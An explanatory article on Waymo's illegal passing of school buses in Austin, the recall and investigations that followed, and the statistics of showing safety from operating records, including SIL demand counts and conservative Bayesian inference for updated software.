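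On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo's remedy was already in place, so nobody had to bring in a car.

### Violations during and after the update

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

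Waymo's assurance was premature, but those five violations do not establish that the remedy failed. The district's videos of the 19 violations run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo did not finish installing the update until three days later, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

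Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient. A suspension would have stopped the error immediately, as grounding did for the Boeing 737 MAX. But human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, would have made some of the same trips.

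Violations continued after the update was complete. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports four more violations between 11 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recorded cases.

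In early December, the district also offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked with them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said "another two or three violations" followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, and in January it was still reviewing what it had learned. It has not said whether this work led to software changes before the later violations, so those violations do not show that a correction passed the trial and then failed on the road. A parking lot also lacks much of what makes a real stop difficult, such as several lanes of traffic and other drivers who ignore the bus.

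The Austin counts are too small to show whether the November update helped. Five violations occurred in the eight weeks after 17 November, or about 0.6 a week. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about 12 would have been expected, with a 2% chance of five or fewer. But if holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the chance of five or fewer rises to 24%. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, without giving figures.

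### The mistake by a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the violation of 12 January and points to a different cause from the one given in the recall.

An empty Waymo taxi was travelling towards a school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop.

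The January case was a repeat if the error is defined broadly, as a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, but it was probably a new error if the definition is narrowed to the software driving on because it calculates that it is blocking the bus. Engineers need the narrow definition to tell whether the update did what they intended. The broad definition matters more to the children crossing the road, and the district used it to count violations.

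The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* that the agency has since added a 25 March violation to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

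### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it identified in its first evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate; it is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

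Incidents may have become less frequent after the remedy even though most of them happened then, because the later period was much longer. The remedy came 89 days after the faulty release, and the query came 354 days after the remedy. If the daily number of incidents had fallen by 70%, about 54% of them would still have happened after the remedy. Publicity may also have led people to report incidents they would previously have ignored. NHTSA may have used different dates in its evaluation, but outsiders cannot calculate a rate without those dates and the total number of incidents.

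That total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If it includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, NHTSA must know of at least 20 later ones. Public reports from Austin describe only seven of these: the five up to 12 January, another on 14 January and the one in March. The rest could come from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

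Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations fits the published dates, though nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it. It would be good evidence of improvement if Austin's cameras and police kept working as before. There were seven violations in the 18 weeks from the remedy to 25 March, or about 0.38 a week. If the schools were open for 20 of the weeks between then and the query, that rate would have produced about eight more violations, with about a one in 2,000 chance of none.

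Waymo's later changes may therefore have worked even if the November remedy was inadequate. But a citation requires a camera to record the car, a reviewer to forward the video and the police to confirm the violation, so there may be violations even in a period without citations, especially in cities whose buses have no cameras.

### Comparing the fleet with individual drivers

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses. About 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, an opinion article in School Transportation News, puts the share who reoffend at 1%. Waymo, by contrast, had 24 violations.

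Treating the fleet as one driver is partly fair. Waymo itself calls its software "the Waymo Driver", and if lessons from one car are applied to all of them, one citation should have been enough to prevent repeat violations.

However, Waymo's software drives many cars at once. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. Suppose a person who has received a citation meets 20 more stopped buses that semester and has a 0.1% chance of illegally passing each one. That person has a 98% chance of avoiding a second violation. An equally careful fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week in Austin would commit about one violation a week. Pickford's figure therefore does not show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than the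 drivers he described.

The 98% figure also doesn't show that people learned from their citations. Suppose 500,000 people drive in the area and 7,000 receive a citation during the semester. Then 98.6% of drivers receive none, so the drivers who had already received one would be doing no better than everyone else. Someone who received a first citation in December also had little time to receive a second.

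Hafezizadeh offers more direct evidence that people learned. He told School Transportation News that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the district began working with its camera contractor, and cited a decrease in repeat offenders. But if the lower figure covers only part of a school year, violations may not have fallen.

Comparing shares would avoid the question of what counts as one driver. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.3% of the 7,000, if both counts cover the same months. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share, or the number of violations per encounter. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include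 them.

A fair comparison would need:

- the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met, by city, date and software version;
- the number that human drivers met, which the district could estimate if its cameras also counted the vehicles that stopped;
- every violation by either group under one definition, whether or not the police issued a citation;
- the type of road and the direction of approach, since a bus across four lanes is easier to misjudge than one directly ahead.

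An analyst would also need each group's violations per encounter before and after it was notified of a first violation, to compare learning as well as driving. NHTSA may already have some of the Waymo data. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. Waymo has said it is confident that it is safer around school buses than human drivers, but its low crash rates don't include violations that hurt nobody.

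### Which links failed

Waymo's own monitoring found the fault in the recall, so detection (link 1) worked in that case. It may have worked less well for earlier cases. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad, although Reuters later reported six. If any of these happened before the August release, those had another cause, which Waymo has not publicly described.

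The diagnosis (link 2) was incomplete. Waymo's engineers found a specific cause, but the remote assistant's mistake in January was apparently a separate cause. There may have been others. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the time the update was complete, so at least seven of the Austin cases either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count. The causes of the December violations remain unknown.

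The correction was too narrow (link 3) if its purpose was to stop the cars from passing school buses. We don't know whether it eliminated the particular fault it addressed, but the recall query could establish this. There is no public evidence that it broke anything else (link 4), but outsiders would need results from before and after the update to check. The August release did break something, although nothing suggests that Waymo intended it as a correction.

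Distribution (link 5) seems to have succeeded, at least for the software. Waymo reports that it updated every affected car, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. But the driving system also depends on remote assistants, and a software update cannot correct their mistakes. Waymo has to train each assistant, and assistants can forget what they learned.

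## How much operating history a safety claim needs

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Whether a clean record like this is good evidence depends on how often the error used to occur and how many chances it has had to recur. Engineers can calculate the minimum operating history they need to support a safety claim about a corrected or new system.

### Counting clean demands

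Suppose a protective function has a pfd of p and the demands on it are independent. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, engineers who see n clean demands can reject a pfd of p or worse at 95% confidence. For any confidence level c, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c, so n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. At 95% confidence, the engineers therefore need about 3/p clean demands. For a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995.

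Equipment that works continuously has a failure rate λ instead of a pfd. Its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so the engineers need about 3/λ failure-free hours. The table applies both formulas to the weakest performance that each SIL allows.

| SIL | Weakest pfd allowed | Clean demands needed | Weakest hourly rate allowed | Clean running time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
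| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The SIL 4 figure for continuous operation comes to about 3 × 10⁸ hours.

According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), 95% confidence here means that if the true failure rate were worse than the stated limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. To calculate that chance, engineers also need to state what they thought it was before the test.

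Even a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands, and so of failing the test. After one failure, the engineers can leave the system unchanged and extend the test. The chance of at most one failure, when m are expected, is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.7. At the required pfd of 1 in 1,000, that means about 4,740 demands in total, with no further failures. A second failure would raise the total to about 6,300. If the engineers correct the fault instead of extending the test, they have a new version, and its count starts from zero unless they can justify carrying over earlier evidence.

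### Checking that a correction worked

The same formula applies to a repeated error, with encounters in place of demands. If an error used to occur once in 500 encounters, about 1,500 clean encounters after the correction are enough to reject an unchanged rate. Engineers need about 15,000 clean encounters to reject a rate of 1 in 5,000 and so show that the correction made the error at least ten times rarer.

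This assumes that they know the old rate well. Suppose they have seen the error only once, on the 500th encounter, and have had n clean encounters since correcting it. If the correction did nothing, the error was equally likely to fall anywhere in the full record of 500 + n encounters. The chance that it fell in the first 500 is 500/(500 + n), which does not drop to 5% until n reaches 9,500. A company that corrects an error after a single occurrence, as a careful company should, therefore needs about six times as many clean encounters to show that the correction helped as it would if it knew the old rate well.

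The time needed to gather enough operating history depends on how often the situation arises. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of stopped school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, the fleet would encounter 1,500 in less than a week and 15,000 in about two months. A solar plant that experiences three deep voltage dips a year would need 500 years to ride through 1,500 of them, and a hundred such plants together would need five years.

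Clean encounters also test only the situation that the engineers corrected. A correction can introduce a fault somewhere else. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that there is no limit to how much a bad correction could reduce reliability. They see no way to gain confidence that a correction has not reduced it except to run the whole system for a long time without a failure caused by the change.

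### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, regulators required extremely low failure rates from some computers. For civil airliners, the requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

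In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With one unit on test, engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. They would wait 114,000 years with ten units, about the most that Butler and Finelli thought a test budget would normally allow, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

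Correcting faults as engineers find them and extrapolating the improvement may still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would be so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

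Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voting device takes the majority answer, so the system should fail only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Engineers could calculate this rate by measuring each version separately.

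Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. If two versions failed together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

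Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by estimating future reliability from a failure-free record. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure to expect an even chance of it lasting another 10⁹. Someone who claims much more than the record supports must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

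Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know that a system is this reliable before it has been in service for a very long time.

The limit is also less severe for equipment that acts rarely, because engineers can simulate demands faster than they arise in service. At one simulated demand a minute, the 29,956 failure-free demands for SIL 4 would take three weeks. Butler and Finelli say such tests are feasible for slow systems, but not for a flight control computer that processes ten or more inputs a second. They add that someone must also check whether each response was correct, which can take longer than the test itself.

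British nuclear guidelines of the time never let designers assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection as well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

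### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They applied the formula for a clean record to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

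| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column allow for failures during the test and give an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer if it really is. Smaller improvements are much harder to establish. A company would need 215 billion miles of driving to show that its cars cause 5% fewer deaths.

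Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they release a car. They estimated that 100 cars would need 400 years to complete one of their longer tests, of 8.8 billion miles. Derek Jones, a software engineer, called that estimate "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to justify mass operation in the first place, and Jones's fleet could exist only after someone had permitted it.

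Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for a test fleet, but they did so while running a taxi service. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that 50 million of those miles came in the latest quarter. A large fleet can therefore produce the evidence quickly, but the public shares the risk while it does.

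The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths in any crash involving the cars, whoever was at fault. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

The benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars became safer. An automated fleet that only matched the 1994 rate would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013.

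### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers often want to install equipment that has already run elsewhere for years. If they can show the equipment is "proven in use", IEC 61508 allows them to rely on that record instead of evidence that the manufacturer followed the prescribed development process. Zhao and colleagues note that EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, also allows such arguments.

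A long time on the market is not enough. Under IEC 61508, the engineers have to document that:

- the record covers the same configuration of the equipment, and its functions are limited and clearly specified;
- the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, including the environment, the settings and the connected systems;
- the users had an effective way of detecting and reporting failures;
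- the record is long enough to support the failure rate that the new safety function needs.

If anything differs, they have to analyse whether the difference could expose a dangerous fault.

Suppose the water company's forty pump controllers had run for five years without a recorded dangerous failure. That is about 1.75 million hours, enough to reject a rate above 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the length of the record would support SIL 1 but not SIL 2. SIL 2 would require about eight and a half years without a recorded dangerous failure at the forty stations. Even a much longer record would be weak evidence for a buyer in a mountain valley with poor radio reception. The record would also be unsound for the original stations if float switches had been stopping the pumps and nobody had counted those events as failures.

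Littlewood and Strigini show that a supplier's success with similar products adds little confidence in a new one by itself. If ten earlier products all met their targets and the buyer knows nothing else, the next one has an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of meeting its target and about an 8% chance of missing it. This calculation assumes that the new product is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software.

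### When the assumptions fail

The formula describes the best case, in which neither the system nor its environment changes, so a record that is too short by this formula is also too short in practice. Strigini concedes that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but argues that the calculation is still useful for exposing claims based on far too little evidence.

Test results often aren't independent because engineers repeat the same tests. Fixed-rule software usually responds the same way each time it receives the same inputs in the same state. If engineers test 300 different situations ten times each, they have 3,000 results, but only 300 are useful. With those, they can reject a pfd of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000.

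A change in the operational profile can undermine a safety claim even more. Suppose a system fails only in freezing weather, on one demand in 100. In a mild region where one demand in 1,000 arises in freezing weather, its pfd is 1 in 100,000, and it has a 97% chance of handling 2,995 demands without a failure. In a region where one demand in five arises in freezing weather, the pfd is 1 in 500, which is 200 times higher, and testing in the mild region would probably not reveal this. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

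Operating history becomes weaker evidence in proportion to the share of failures that go undetected. If the operator notices only half of all failures, it takes about 6,000 apparently clean demands to reject a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and if the operator notices one in ten, it takes about 30,000. Nobody knows the actual share, but a company can estimate it by introducing known faults and counting how many its monitoring catches.

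The number of demands can also be missing. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from the crashes those companies report.

### Pooling the record of a fleet

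One controller would have to run for thousands of years to support a SIL 3 claim, but 10,000 identical controllers accumulate almost 88 million hours in a year. If none fails dangerously, engineers can reject a rate above 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is well within SIL 3. Pooling the hours is valid if the units run the same version, operate in the same mix of conditions and fail for local reasons, such as a worn sensor or an unusual sequence of readings at one site.

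Pooling also helps engineers find rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one machine would probably never see such an error, but a fleet of 5,000 machines would produce it about once a year.

The calculation does not hold when one event triggers the fault in every unit. Suppose all 10,000 controllers will fail during a certain kind of grid disturbance, which occurs once in 20 years on average. The fleet has about a 95% chance of getting through its first year without such a disturbance. That year would provide 10,000 clean unit-years but only one year of evidence about this fault. To reject a rate of once in 20 years, engineers would need about 60 clean calendar years, and adding more controllers would not shorten the wait. The same problem arises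 on a smaller scale when one voltage dip reaches twenty solar plants with identical settings. If all twenty ride through it, the result is closer to one successful demand than to twenty.

An average can also hide a site where the equipment works badly. Suppose 1% of a fleet's demands come from a mountain valley where the pfd is 1 in 20, and the equipment never fails anywhere else. The overall pfd is 1 in 2,000, and the fleet has about a 22% chance of passing 2,995 demands without a failure. If it passes, the engineers would correctly claim a pfd better than 1 in 1,000 for the fleet, while people in the valley relied on equipment that fails on 1 in 20 demands.

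Phil Koopman makes the related criticism that the dashboards where driverless car companies publish their totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Before pooling a record, engineers should divide it by site, software version and operating condition, and check whether failures cluster more than chance would explain. A record with no failures cannot show clusters, so they also need to know how many demands each group faced. In the mountain valley example, the 2,995 failure-free demands would include only about 30 from the valley, enough to reject a pfd of about 1 in 10 there. For faults with a shared trigger, engineers should count the separate occasions when the trigger arose, not the number of units running at the time.

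## Combining earlier evidence with a short or interrupted record

Engineers usually know something about a system before it handles its first real demand, from reviewing the design, running tests and perhaps building similar systems. Bayesian inference can include this evidence, while the classical calculation, which requires about 3/p failure-free demands for a pfd of p, leaves it out.

An assessor begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. After each result, the assessor raises the probability of the rates that made the result likely and lowers the others. Statisticians call the updated probabilities the posterior.

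Strigini (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger who knows only this about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. If the model then completes 500 flights safely, the passenger's risk falls to about seven in a million, because a bad model would have had only a 0.7% chance of doing so. If the bad models had one accident in 10,000 flights instead, 500 safe flights would hardly change the odds.

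### Why a convenient prior can mislead

A real system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) could take many values rather than one of two known ones, so a full prior has to give a probability for each. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and many choose a standard curve for the prior instead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the curve adds assumptions that nobody has defended.

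Two common choices are the uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Statisticians use both when they have little prior knowledge. But the choice of prior alone changes how many clean demands an assessor needs to reach 95% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or better, from about 2,994 with the uniform prior to about 1,920 with the Jeffreys prior.

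The choice of prior matters less when there are more failures. In road-testing examples by Zhao and colleagues, the uniform prior requires 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior after one fatality, but only 1% more after 43. Assessors of safety-critical systems depend on the prior the most because those systems rarely fail.

A more optimistic prior can also hide a strong assumption. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000 in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Adopting it is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and then seeing 999 demands without a failure. A statement such as "the probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 is at least 80%" is much easier to defend.

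### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a partial statement of this kind. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the pfd is no worse than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also sets a floor, the lowest physically credible pfd, because even perfect software runs on hardware that can break.

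Infinitely many full priors fit these statements. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound p after the test. The proof of Theorem 1 does this in three steps:

1. It replaces any prior with an equivalent one that has at most three possible pfds: one no worse than ε, one between ε and p, and one worse than p.
2. It moves all the probability from the middle value to the bad one, which always lowers the final confidence.
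3. It moves the two remaining values to wherever they lower the confidence most.

For a clean record of n demands, this puts probability θ on a pfd of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a pfd only just worse than p. Good systems are then as likely as possible to fail the test, and bad ones are as hard as possible to detect. If ε is below p, the assessor can claim a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

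The least favourable prior for the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) differs from the one for confidence in a bound on the pfd, and Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one produces optimistic results.

### A worked example

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. Suppose engineers set the same bound for a new protective function (p = 10⁻³) but aim for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ (ε = 10⁻⁴), and before testing they are 90% confident that they have achieved it (θ = 0.9). They then need about 830 demands without a failure to be 95% confident that the function meets the bound, compared with 2,995 under the classical rule.

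| Confidence before the test that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ (θ) | Clean demands for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

CBI requires fewer demands than the classical rule only if θ is above about 56%. At 95%, the engineers need no test, because they already have the required confidence.

The figures of 830 and 2,995 demands are based on different meanings of confidence. Classical confidence describes only the test, while Bayesian confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim itself. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would pass 830 demands 44% of the time, so the shorter test is weak evidence by itself. An assessor who starts with θ = 10% can be sure of only 62% confidence even after 2,995 demands without a failure.

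The partial prior also limits what the engineers can claim. To support a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, just above their goal, they need about 75,000 clean demands, compared with 27,000 under the classical rule. No clean record, however long, will support a bound below 10⁻⁴, because they have given no reason to believe that the system is better than that.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a fleet of driverless cars must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. This falls to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer, but rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

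These calculations assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study how doubts about that assumption affect a conservative claim.

### After one failure

CBI becomes much stricter once the system fails. A failure is the strongest evidence against the claim if good systems almost never fail, so the least favourable prior moves the good systems from only just good enough, where a clean record counts least, down to the floor. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ and θ = 0.9, the engineers in the example need about 7,660 demands in total, including the failed one, compared with about 4,740 under the classical rule. Without a floor, their confidence falls to zero and no later record can restore it.

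The type of failure can matter too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a driverless car that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can eventually regain 95% confidence. If the assessor learns that the failure was a false alarm but has set a floor only for the two types combined, the partial prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero permanently. Setting a floor for each type avoids this. Incomplete failure logs can therefore support claims that the full record would not, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

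### When the software changes

The simplest way to treat a corrected version is to restart the count at zero. In the example, the new version needs another 830 clean demands if the engineers can justify 90% confidence in it too. If the function faces ten demands a week, that takes about 19 months, so a company that updates it every three months will never finish the count.

Carrying the old record over unchanged avoids the wait for a new one. This is valid if the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, are a good reason to doubt that.

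Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which the assessor keeps the partial prior for the old version and adds a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old version's. The assessor then uses CBI to find the least favourable joint prior, where a joint prior gives a probability to every pair of old and new failure rates. The least favourable one has three possibilities: both versions just meet the goal, both are just worse than the required bound, or the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the bound.

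Suppose the old version in the example handled 830 demands without a failure. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, their formula gives these requirements for the new version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further clean demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 95% | 912 |
| 90% | 1,454 |
| 80% | 2,189 |

At 95% and below, the engineers need more demands than if they restarted the count with θ = 0.9, even though they also have the old record. This is because restarting assumes they are already 90% confident that the new version itself meets the goal, while with the joint prior they assume only that it is probably no worse than the old one. Engineers who can justify the stronger assumption should use it.

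A long clean record can also weaken the claim for the new version. With φ = 99%, 10,000 clean demands on the old version are enough to accept the new one without a test. After 30,000, the new version needs about 1,580 clean demands of its own. A system that barely met the goal would have had only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 demands without a failure, so the old version was probably better than its engineers had planned. The least favourable explanation is that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it much worse.

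Regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues cite the American rule for new medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and the French requirement that a change to a railway leave it at least as safe overall. They also show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for a new system gives optimistic predictions after clean tests, even when the new system is certainly no worse. An assessor might think this choice of prior is safe because the new system is no worse than the old one.

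Suppose, for example, that the old system has a 90% chance of a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of a pfd of 1 in 10. If the assessor uses this as the prior for the new system, 100 demands without a failure practically rule out the bad case and leave an expected pfd of about 1 in 10,000. But perhaps the new design improved the bad case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, which also made the remaining fault harder to find. A system with a pfd of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of passing the same test, so the expected pfd after the test is about 1 in 2,000.

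### Extending operation gradually

A company can also justify a limited amount of operation at a time. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose claims about a finite period, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will have no accident caused by its self-driving functions in the next year. Safe operation extends the "confidence horizon", the period for which the risk stays acceptable.

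Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system will never cause an accident, but don't know how often it would cause one if they are wrong. Before it runs, they can guarantee only a 90% chance of an accident-free period. If a hundred cars then drive for a year without an accident, even the least favourable prior gives at least a 97% chance that the next 100 car-years will also be accident-free, and about a 95% chance for the next 300. Those 300 car-years would take the same fleet three years, or one year if the company triples its size. Bishop and colleagues use this relation to control how fast a fleet grows.

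They consider the problem easier for a self-driving metro train or a factory crane than for cars sold to millions of people, because the environment is simpler and there is less pressure to change the design quickly. Many infrastructure controllers have the same advantages.

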